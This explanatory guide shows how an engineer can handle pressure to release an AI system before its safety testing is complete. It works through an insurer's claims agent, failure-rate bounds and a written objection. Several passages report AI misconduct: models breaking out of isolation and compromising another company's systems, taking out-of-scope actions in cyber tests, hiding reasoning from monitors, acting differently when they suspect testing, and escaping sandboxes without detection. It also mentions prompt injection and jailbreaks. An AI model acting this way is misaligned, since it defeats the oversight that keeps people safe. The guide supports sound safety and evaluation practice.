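# How an engineer should respond when a manager pushes to release an AI system before safety testing is complete

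## How an AI release is decided and where the pressure comes from

Companies do safety testing before release to check whether an AI system can cause harm through misuse, bad behaviour or failed safeguards. Large AI developers plan these tests in advance, then hold a formal release review, where named people decide whether to release the system. Sometimes an engineer on the project knows that a manager wants to release it before the tests are finished. How much an early release matters depends first on what the unfinished tests were meant to check.

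### What the tests look for

Some tests measure what a model could help a person do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes evaluations that check a model for especially dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to aid a cyberattack. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists chemical, biological and cyber risks, and the risk of a model acting on its own, in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In the more demanding tests, evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialist data, to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. These tests are slow and expensive because they require custom datasets and outside experts.

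In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. They may look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red-teamers can adapt to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. A red-team exercise that stops early can still appear on a checklist as done.

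Testers also examine the safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A company may be willing to release a very capable model if its safeguards work, so it needs evidence about both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* provides for two documents, one on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and one on whether the safeguards work.

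Testers also examine the model's own behaviour, including what it does when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI tests whether its models slip past security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to measure how a new model tends to act, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). These tests are most informative when run on the version that will ship. Developers often keep training a model during testing, and testers may receive a checkpoint, an intermediate version. Results from a checkpoint apply to the final model only if the later training changed little that matters.

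### Two meanings of "complete"

"Complete" testing can mean that the team has run every test it planned, or that the evidence is good enough to support a decision. If they use different meanings, a manager who calls the testing complete and an engineer who calls it unfinished may both be right.

A team can run every planned test and still lack the evidence it needs, sometimes because it had too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, and outside testers who get only one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). People also need time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to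 state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. It treats a few hours or days as a sign of rushed risk management and notes that this has happened in past releases.

The test plan itself may also miss something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model after it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because bugs often escape testers, especially those with little access or few resources.

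An unfinished test may repeat one the team has already run, or concern a feature the release does not include. The manager then has a fair argument that the evidence is sufficient, and the engineer should be ready to hear it.

A safety case is the closest thing to a formal version of "good enough". It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI. Since even the leading developers have no settled standard for how much evidence is enough, a company has to make that judgement, and it matters who makes it.

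### Who takes part in the decision

The engineer usually knows the state of the tests best but has no formal vote. The engineer's manager sets the team's priorities and answers to others for the schedule. A product lead speaks for customers and the launch plan. If the company has a safety team, it runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and advises. Executives make the final decision on important releases, and the board supervises the executives.

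Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who have studied the risk most closely therefore advise leaders who make the decision and also answer for the company's commercial results. Other companies divide the authority differently, and they usually explain how in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which risks they test for and what must be in place before release.

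Most companies that release AI products build on another firm's model instead of training their own. An insurer might release a claims assistant this way without having a safety team, a safety framework or anything called a release review. The decision to release then tends to fall to a product lead and an engineering manager, perhaps with a lawyer or a security officer. The engineer who built the assistant may be the only person who has thought about how it could fail.

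Someone at such a company is likely to point out, correctly, that the developer has already tested the model. But the developer's system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results, does not cover the insurer's instructions, customer records or connected tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evaluations fail to capture the risks of using a model in new domains and for new tasks, and a claims assistant may well involve both.

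Small companies are also badly placed to catch problems after launch. Fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). A promise to release now and monitor the system afterwards means little if nobody is assigned to do it.

### Release to the company's own staff

A manager may suggest giving the system to employees first and finishing the tests before the public gets it. This compromise is often sensible. OpenAI found the failures that its tests had missed by monitoring limited use by its staff. But giving the system to employees is still a release, and it carries its own risks.

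Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that AI systems for internal use often have fewer safeguards than public ones, because the company trusts its staff more than anonymous customers. Some companies use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also have much wider access, such as the ability to read private code, write to experimental code or start training runs. Nobody outside the company can see what goes wrong, since there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers testing the product.

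OpenAI describes the step similarly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, which separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a model moves from isolated research to everyday staff use, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before the move, it requires tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it.

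*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft of the model and harmful actions by the system itself as dangers that exist even before public release. OpenAI has confirmed one such case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal security tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face.

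An older model can also pose a new risk when a laboratory uses it internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts any model that does privileged tasks inside a laboratory as internally deployed, even if the public can use it too. The risk comes from the model's access and task, so a model that passed its tests as a public chatbot may need more tests before it gets permission to change production code.

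An engineer should check whether the company's review process covers internal use by staff. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to covered models that the company deploys externally, but only in some cases to internal deployment.

### Where the pressure comes from

Competition is the most visible source of pressure. When a rival launches a better model, customers can switch within days, so a company with a nearly finished system has a strong reason to launch early. A rival's launch can also affect a company's formal rules. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may, under certain conditions, adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

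Once a company has given customers or investors a release date, it has to explain any delay publicly. Safety testing comes near the end of a project, so when earlier work runs late and the date stays fixed, less time is left for testing, even if nobody has decided that safety matters less.

Revenue creates pressure to release, because a model earns nothing until customers can use it, and at a smaller company one contract may depend on the launch. Money can also influence the tests. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that companies which evaluate their own products tend to design tests to confirm that a system is ready, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. This claim about incentives does not show that any particular company's tests are weak, but it is a good reason to ask who chose the tests and what result would have stopped the launch.

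The manager may also have good reasons to push for release. Delay keeps a useful product from people who want it, and the company may lose customers to a competitor that tests less. Some failures appear only in real use, so testing before release can't find them all. OpenAI makes this last argument from its own experience, but that was with a small group of users, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw access. It does not support a full launch before important tests are finished.

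### OpenAI's shortened testing in 2025

Worries about management incentives inside AI laboratories go back some years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person at an unnamed laboratory blamed its "lax approach to safety" on not wanting to slow down the work.

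The Financial Times gave a more specific account on 11 April 2025 in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had less than a week for some of the newer models and quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The sources attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

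The complaints were about the choice of models to test as well as the schedule. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, including fine-tuning models to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers had also worked on checkpoints instead of the final models, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

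OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released, and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The claim about efficiency is plausible, because automated tests can do in days what once took weeks. But automation does much less to shorten the time experts need to think about a surprising result, and it does not address the complaint that the most demanding tests had covered only older models. No law then set a minimum for testing. OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the American and British governments, and the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect only that August.

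### The position in late 2026

By November 2026, the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had moved from how many days testers should get to whether the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely at all. Many employees no longer believe they can, according to Mills (2026), whose Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and employees also told Axios that they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

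The sources are anonymous, and "many" is not a measured share of the staff. But they describe a specific technical worry, that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false "cover story" to the people monitoring them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already noted that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, another two weeks of the same testing will reveal little about how it behaves in real use. An engineer at a frontier laboratory may therefore have to argue about the quality of the finished tests as well as the number of unfinished ones.

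In the replies Mills reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the problem is hard. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. 日本時事新聞 reports that these include a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and noted that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Staff at both companies have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In response to that idea, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

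## Working out which tests are missing and how much they matter

A manager can easily dismiss "testing isn't finished" because it is true of almost every release. The engineer can give others something they can check by listing, for every planned test, whether it ran, on which version of the system, what it found and what harm the team designed it to catch. The written objection can use the same list.

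### Listing the planned tests

Suppose a large insurer is about to launch an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to handle claims. The agent can read customers' documents, change records and issue payments. An invented list for it might look like this:

| Planned test | Did it run? | Version | Result so far | Harm it should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated claims | 600 of 3,000 runs | Launch version | No harmful actions | Wrong payments, damaged records |
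| Hidden instructions in customers' documents | Yes, all 200 runs | Previous version | 3 failures, then a fix | Outsiders taking control of the agent, leaked records |
| Red-teaming | 2 of 5 rounds | Launch version | 1 jailbreak, still open | Help with fraudulent claims |
| Voice calls | No | None | None | Private details given to the wrong caller |

The only finished test on this list may be the biggest problem, because the team found three failures, changed the agent and never repeated the runs. Nobody knows whether the fix works. The voice test hasn't started, but that may not matter if the launch leaves out voice calls.

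A version includes the agent's instructions and connected tools as well as the model, and changing any of them can make an old test result unreliable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the launch version also misses the risks of earlier internal use.

The results need exact counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a form for reporting the number of trials, the number of failures and what the team counted as one trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows why the definition of a trial matters. It gave four failures on 328 prompts, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can't work out how often a single response failed, which is what a user would want to know. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a red-team exercise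 as a trial, because a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, are a single trial.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a proposed method for testing agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. In one of its examples, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the range of plausible success rates still extends down to 78.9%, so the team can't yet say that the agent meets the standard. Many half-finished tests belong in this category, and "inconclusive" is a more useful label for them than "in progress".

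### Ranking the gaps

A gap in testing matters more if the possible harm is severe, if it could reach many people and if nobody could undo it. An engineer who treats every missing test as equally serious gives the manager a good reason to ignore all of them.

The number of people exposed is usually easy to estimate from the launch plan, but deliberate attacks need to be considered separately. Ordinary customers might trigger a rare failure once in 10,000 claims, while a fraudster who finds it can trigger it repeatedly and tell others how to do the same.

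Whether the company can undo a release depends partly on how it releases the model. If the company hosts the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy and the company can't recall those copies. A test that could wait a week for a hosted model may therefore be essential before the company publishes the weights.

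Switching off a hosted agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. The insurer can correct a wrong entry in a record and may recover a wrong payment, but it can't take back medical details that have reached a stranger.

The hidden-instruction test should come first on the insurer's list. The harm it checks for is severe and partly irreversible, outsiders can cause it on purpose, and repeating the test takes only 200 runs. The open jailbreak is also urgent. The simulated claims come next, since they cover the harms that could affect the most customers. The voice test goes last, if someone has confirmed that the feature is off.

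### What 600 clean runs can establish

The simulated claims are the hardest gap to judge because the results so far are good. The agent has completed 600 of the 3,000 planned runs without taking a harmful action. It launches in four days and will then handle 200,000 tasks a day.

Let p be the chance that the agent does something harmful in any one run. The chance that a run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean streak very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

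(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, stresses that "zero events detected" does not mean a treatment is harmless.

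After 600 clean runs, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. At 200,000 tasks a day, that is up to 1,000 harmful actions a day. If all 3,000 runs are clean, the bound falls to 0.1%, or up to 200 a day.

An engineer can accurately say that the tests so far can't rule out 1,000 harmful actions a day. These figures aren't forecasts, though, and the true rate may be zero, so the manager could easily rebut a claim that the agent will take that many.

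The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 60 of the 600 runs involved a payment, the bound for payments is 3/60, or 5%. The engineer should check which runs the team did first. If the team left payments until last, it could be a fifth of the way through with no evidence about the most expensive mistakes. With four days left, it can still do those runs next.

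The rarer a failure is, the more test runs a team needs to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a common failure. In 9 of 43 cybersecurity test runs with open internet access, the company's Mythos 5 model took actions that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a team would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem at least once in ten runs.

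Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much rarer failure. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That is about one in 47,000, and a 3,000-run test would miss a failure that rare about 94% of the time. But the incidents happened after a setup error had connected the models to the internet, so the rate was probably far higher in tests with that error. The insurer's agent may likewise fail at a different rate on real claims than in a tidy simulation.

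### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Testers tend to write one scenario and produce many variations of it. If the agent handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra run adds less evidence than an independent run would. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 25 variations and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The insurer's 600 runs would then count as about 176 independent runs, and the bound would rise from 0.5% to 1.7%, or up to 3,400 harmful actions a day. The correction is approximate, but this kind of similarity always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

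The calculation also assumes that the team notices every harmful action. If an automatic checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

The runs must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the collections are poor imitations of real attacks. But without some reason to think that the tests resemble real use, engineers can't use a clean result to put an upper limit on the failure rate after launch. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical guarantees for agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test. The insurer's engineer can at least compare the simulated claims with a sample of last month's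 real ones, including those with illegible forms or contradictory dates.

Finally, the agent must behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence on this in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

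A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave normally, so the 96% figure does not show that the results were wrong. Other evidence suggests that suspicion sometimes affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own review of the model's internal states, which linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with the closely related Fable 5.2. When a line was added to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The result comes from a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

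The effect can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

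The engineer can check for this by reading a sample of the 600 transcripts for remarks about being in a test, then rebuilding some scenarios from real claims to see whether the agent acts differently.

### A two-day delay or a staged release

At 400 runs a day, the remaining 2,400 runs will take six days. The launch is in four days, so finishing the test would delay it by two. The alternative is a staged release, in which the agent handles 1% of the tasks and staff handle the rest as before. The agent would then do 2,000 tasks a day and, at the present bound of 0.5%, take up to 10 harmful actions a day instead of up to 1,000.

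The manager may notice that the team can keep testing until the launch, by which time it will have done 2,200 runs. If they are all clean, the bound will be about 0.14%, or up to 270 harmful actions a day at full scale. The two-day delay would then reduce the bound only from 270 a day to 200, which is a much weaker argument for waiting than a reduction from 1,000 to 200. The engineer should calculate this before the manager does. The last 800 runs are still useful, since they would have about a 55% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks. They are most useful if they cover situations that the earlier runs left out.

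A staged release can produce evidence faster than the test. If the first day's 2,000 tasks, all from real customers, contain no failures, they alone give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate. But that requires reviewers to check every task. If they can check only 100 chosen at random and find no failures, the bound is 3%.

Automatic monitoring can help, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try,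 and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps. An insurer's agent is unlikely to face anything like this test, but the result is a reason not to rely on an automatic monitor alone.

A small release can also miss failures that appear only at full scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, not only whether it did, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A team can use the same idea to learn from near misses, although repeating a long agent task many times may cost too much.

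Before a staged release starts, the team should agree who will review the tasks, what would make them stop the agent and how much evidence they need to expand the release. Suppose the insurer wants to move from 1% to 10% of tasks and still keep the upper bound at 10 harmful actions a day. The agent would be doing 20,000 tasks a day, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions has to fall to 0.05%. That takes 6,000 reviewed tasks with no harmful actions, or three days at the 1% stage if reviewers check every task.

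Staged release works for harms that the company can spot quickly and fix. It works poorly for the insurer's hidden-instruction problem, because even one leaked medical file is serious and an attacker may be among the first customers. It doesn't work for published weights, since anyone in the first group could pass on a copy, but a company can host the model for a limited group before deciding whether to publish the weights.

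### The case for releasing before all the tests are done

A manager who says that testing never ends is right. To reduce the bound from 0.1% to 0.01%, the insurer would need 30,000 clean runs, which would take about 74 more days, and the result would still be consistent with up to 20 harmful actions a day. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts provide too little evidence to meet a modest standard. For harms that rare, the team needs another kind of evidence, such as a limit on what the agent can do. If the agent can't issue a payment above £500 without a person's approval, the team doesn't have to prove that it will never try to.

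Tests that found no failures are also evidence. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of completing 600 independent runs without a failure. The manager can fairly say that the team has already ruled out common failures, at least in the situations it tested.

The number 3,000 may be arbitrary. If the team chose it in advance because the company would accept a failure rate of no more than 0.1%, the manager needs a reason to change the standard now. If somebody just picked a round number, 2,200 runs may do just as well. The original test plan should show how the number was chosen, which is one reason Kaur recommends setting the criteria before the tests begin.

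Some missing tests may duplicate finished ones. Kaur found that the two public prompt collections overlap in part, so a team that has run one may learn little from the other. The manager can show that a missing test is a duplicate by matching it to a finished one that covers the same harm, by a similar method, on the same version. If there is such a match, the engineer should take the test off the list. But if the 2,400 missing runs are near-copies of the first 600, those 600 probably include near-copies of one another too, and the present bound is too optimistic.

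The argument that a limited release will yield better evidence is strongest when the company has already prepared for such a release. The manager should be able to name the reviewers, show that staff have practised switching the agent off, and explain how the insurer will repair any mistakes. Records from a similar agent already in use would also help. If the manager has these things and the harms are reversible, the staged release is probably better than the two-day delay.

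Delay can also harm the insurer's customers, who may be waiting weeks for claims that the agent could settle in minutes. Kaur suggests weighing this against the risk by asking how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that the agent's failure rate is an unacceptable 0.1% or an acceptable 0.05%. If a bad release is only twice as bad as a needless delay, about 1,400 clean runs are enough, and the team will have those in two days. If it is ten times as bad, the company needs about 4,600, and if it is a hundred times as bad, about 9,200. A ratio of two may be reasonable for wrong payments that the insurer can reverse the next day. That ratio would be hard to defend for leaked medical records, and at the higher ratios even the full 3,000 runs would be too few.

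## Raising the problem with the manager and putting the objection in writing

The engineer should talk to the manager before sending anything formal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff object formally to a document before it goes out, but tells them to discuss the problem with their supervisor first and expects that to settle most disagreements (NRC, 2020).

### The conversation

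Suppose it is Friday 5 June and the insurer's claims agent launches on Tuesday. The engineer, Ian Lowe, sends his manager, Helen Birch, the list of tests and asks to talk for 20 minutes.

Lowe should first ask who chose Tuesday and what that person knew about the testing. Birch may be passing on a date that an executive set in March, when everyone expected testing to be finished by now. She may also have evidence that Lowe hasn't seen, such as results from a similar agent elsewhere in the company.

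Next he should ask who accepts the risk. A risk acceptance is a written statement by a named decision maker that they know of a risk and choose to proceed. NASA (2023) requires one from the manager responsible for a project, and if people's safety is at stake, those exposed to the risk must also formally agree to it. The insurer's customers won't get that choice, so a named person at the company should be accountable for the risk. The same NASA policy aims to speed up decisions, though Birch may worry that this step will slow things down.

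Lowe can then say in a sentence or two that nobody has repeated the hidden-instruction test since the fix and that 2,400 of the simulated claims have yet to run.

He should also bring options with dates, including Birch's own plan. The figures below assume that testing continues until launch and finds no failures.

| Option | Launch date | Harmful actions the simulated claims can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
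| Full launch as planned | Tuesday 9 June | Up to about 270 a day |
| Staged release: 1% of tasks, with staff checking each one | Tuesday 9 June | Up to about 3 a day |
| Full launch after all 3,000 runs | Thursday 11 June | Up to 200 a day |

The staged release keeps the date, which makes it easier for Birch to accept. The team should repeat the hidden-instruction test first under any of the options. If the fix had changed nothing, the agent would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 200 runs.

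Finally, Lowe should ask Birch which option she wants. If she needs time to think, they should agree on when she'll decide, because the agent will launch on Tuesday unless someone stops it. If she rejects all the alternatives, he can ask what test result would change her mind.

### How managers respond to objections

Lowe has some reason to expect a cool reception. *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (Burris, 2012) used a field study and two experiments to compare employees who challenge accepted policies or practices with employees who speak up to support them. The field study covered 281 store managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. Managers saw employees who challenged more as worse performers and supported their ideas less. How loyal or threatening the speaker seemed helped explain the difference.

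The field study alone might only show that weaker performers complain more, but the experiments make that less likely to be the full explanation. Restaurants are very different from AI development, though the reaction is familiar.

Lowe can honestly present his objection as support for an existing policy. The company's own test plan calls for 3,000 runs, so launching early would change the plan. He might say, "Our plan is to do 3,000 runs. I'd like us to either complete them or change the plan properly." Burris didn't test this wording, and some managers will hear it as a challenge anyway.

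Being on good terms with the manager may not help. MacMillan (2020) distinguishes comments about opportunities from comments about risks, which employees make to prevent harm. The researchers expected employees close to their managers to raise risks more often and the managers to be more receptive. "Neither was true," says Hurst, one of the researchers, in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*.

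Many employees never raise their objections. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published interviews with 40 full-time employees, 34 of whom had at least once felt unable to raise something they thought important. The interviewees came from part-time MBA classes and worked in fields such as consulting and advertising, according to Psych Safety's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. The reason they gave most often for keeping quiet was fear of getting a bad name and damaging relationships. The third most common was that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

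The study included too few people to show how common silence is among engineers. But it gives Lowe and Birch good reason not to assume that Lowe's colleagues agree with the launch plan just because they haven't complained.

### Writing the objection

Lowe should write the objection down the same day, even if the conversation went well. A documented objection gives the facts, the missing tests, the likely harm, a recommendation and the decision he wants, with his name and the date. NASA's process for formal dissent asks the two sides to agree on the facts before they set out their positions, and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition". Lowe can borrow this by asking Birch to check his facts before he sends the final version. It might read:

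> To: Helen Birch, engineering manager
> From: Ian Lowe, engineer
> Date: Friday 5 June
> Subject: Unfinished tests on the claims agent
>
> The agent has done 600 of 3,000 planned simulated claims, with no harmful actions. We haven't repeated the hidden-instruction test since fixing its three failures. The attached list covers the other gaps, including an open jailbreak.
>
> At 200,000 tasks a day, 600 clean runs can't rule out up to 1,000 harmful actions a day, such as wrong payments. If testing stays clean, that limit falls to about 270 by Tuesday. It isn't a forecast. If the fix has failed, outsiders could obtain medical records, and we couldn't get them back.
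>
> I recommend repeating the hidden-instruction test this weekend and holding the launch if it fails. If it passes, we should start on Tuesday with 1% of tasks and have staff check each one.
>
> Please decide by noon on Monday. If you choose a full launch on Tuesday, please reply with your reasons and the name of whoever accepts the risk.
>
> Ian Lowe

Birch can check every figure in this note, and she can agree to the recommendation without missing her deadline. Lowe also says that the limit will be much lower by Tuesday, which is the fact that helps her most. If he had left it out, she could have used the omission to discredit the rest of the note.

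An angrier engineer might have written this:

> I'm really worried about Tuesday. We've barely tested this thing and it's going to leak people's medical records. Management obviously cares more about bonuses than customers. We can't launch until it's safe. I want this on the record.

The note includes Lowe's worry about medical records, but not in a form Birch can act on. "Barely tested" is vague and arguably false, since the agent has 600 clean runs. Nobody knows that it will leak records, and once someone points that out, the whole note will look exaggerated. The remark about bonuses guesses at other people's motives, and Birch will probably respond to it before she gets to the tests, if she gets to them at all. "Until it's safe" doesn't name a test to finish or a date, and the last line sounds like a threat. The NRC tells its staff to be clear and succinct, and to leave out anything that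 others could read as derogatory.

If Birch gives her decision in person, Lowe should confirm it in a short message:

> Helen, thanks for your time this morning. As I understand it, you've decided to launch on Tuesday with 1% of tasks. I'll repeat the hidden-instruction test over the weekend and send you the result by 10 a.m. on Monday, and you'll hold the launch if there are any failures. Please let me know if I've got any of that wrong.

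Once Birch has decided, Lowe should either accept the decision or take it further through the proper channels. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), warns about "churn", which most often happens when a manager has accepted a risk and people keep arguing about it without filing a formal dissent that would force an answer.

### Keeping the record properly

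The objection belongs in the company's own systems, such as email or the project's issue tracker, where others can find it later. It is better to state in the note where the test results are stored than to copy them to a personal laptop. Copying them can break an employment contract, put customers' data at risk, and give the company a reason to dismiss the engineer that is unrelated to the objection. An engineer who thinks they may need copies outside the company should ask a lawyer before taking any.

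A private diary of dates and conversations, with nothing confidential in it, is usually safer. Even a written objection that stays inside the company shouldn't include customers' records or the full text of a working jailbreak, since it may reach people who don't need to see them.

Engineers shouldn't delete messages either, even embarrassing ones. Deleting a message looks worse than having written a rude one, may destroy the engineer's best evidence, and can be illegal if the authorities may want the company's records.

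The most damaging mistake is to send the note only after launch, when nobody can act on it and it looks like an attempt to avoid blame. An engineer who finds the problem late should still report it at once, date the report accurately, and say when they found the problem.

### Boisjoly's memo of July 1985

One of the best-documented cases of engineers objecting to a launch is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first.

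Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had been worried about the joints for a year. After a launch in January 1985, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), he found that hot gas had got past the first O-ring in two joints. That June, engineers found that the first O-ring in a different kind of joint had never sealed and that the gas had begun to erode the second.

On 31 July Boisjoly wrote a memo to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He described the new evidence, warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the joints. Boisjoly's manager added his name to the memo in agreement. Boisjoly's *Pre-Disaster Background* reproduces the memo.

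Boisjoly got the official team he had asked for in his memo. By his account it first met on 15 August, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records that Lund announced it on 20 August. But Boisjoly hadn't asked Thiokol to stop the flights or mentioned cold weather. His colleague Bob Ebeling came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. When a member of the Commission asked whether he had said so, Ebeling replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

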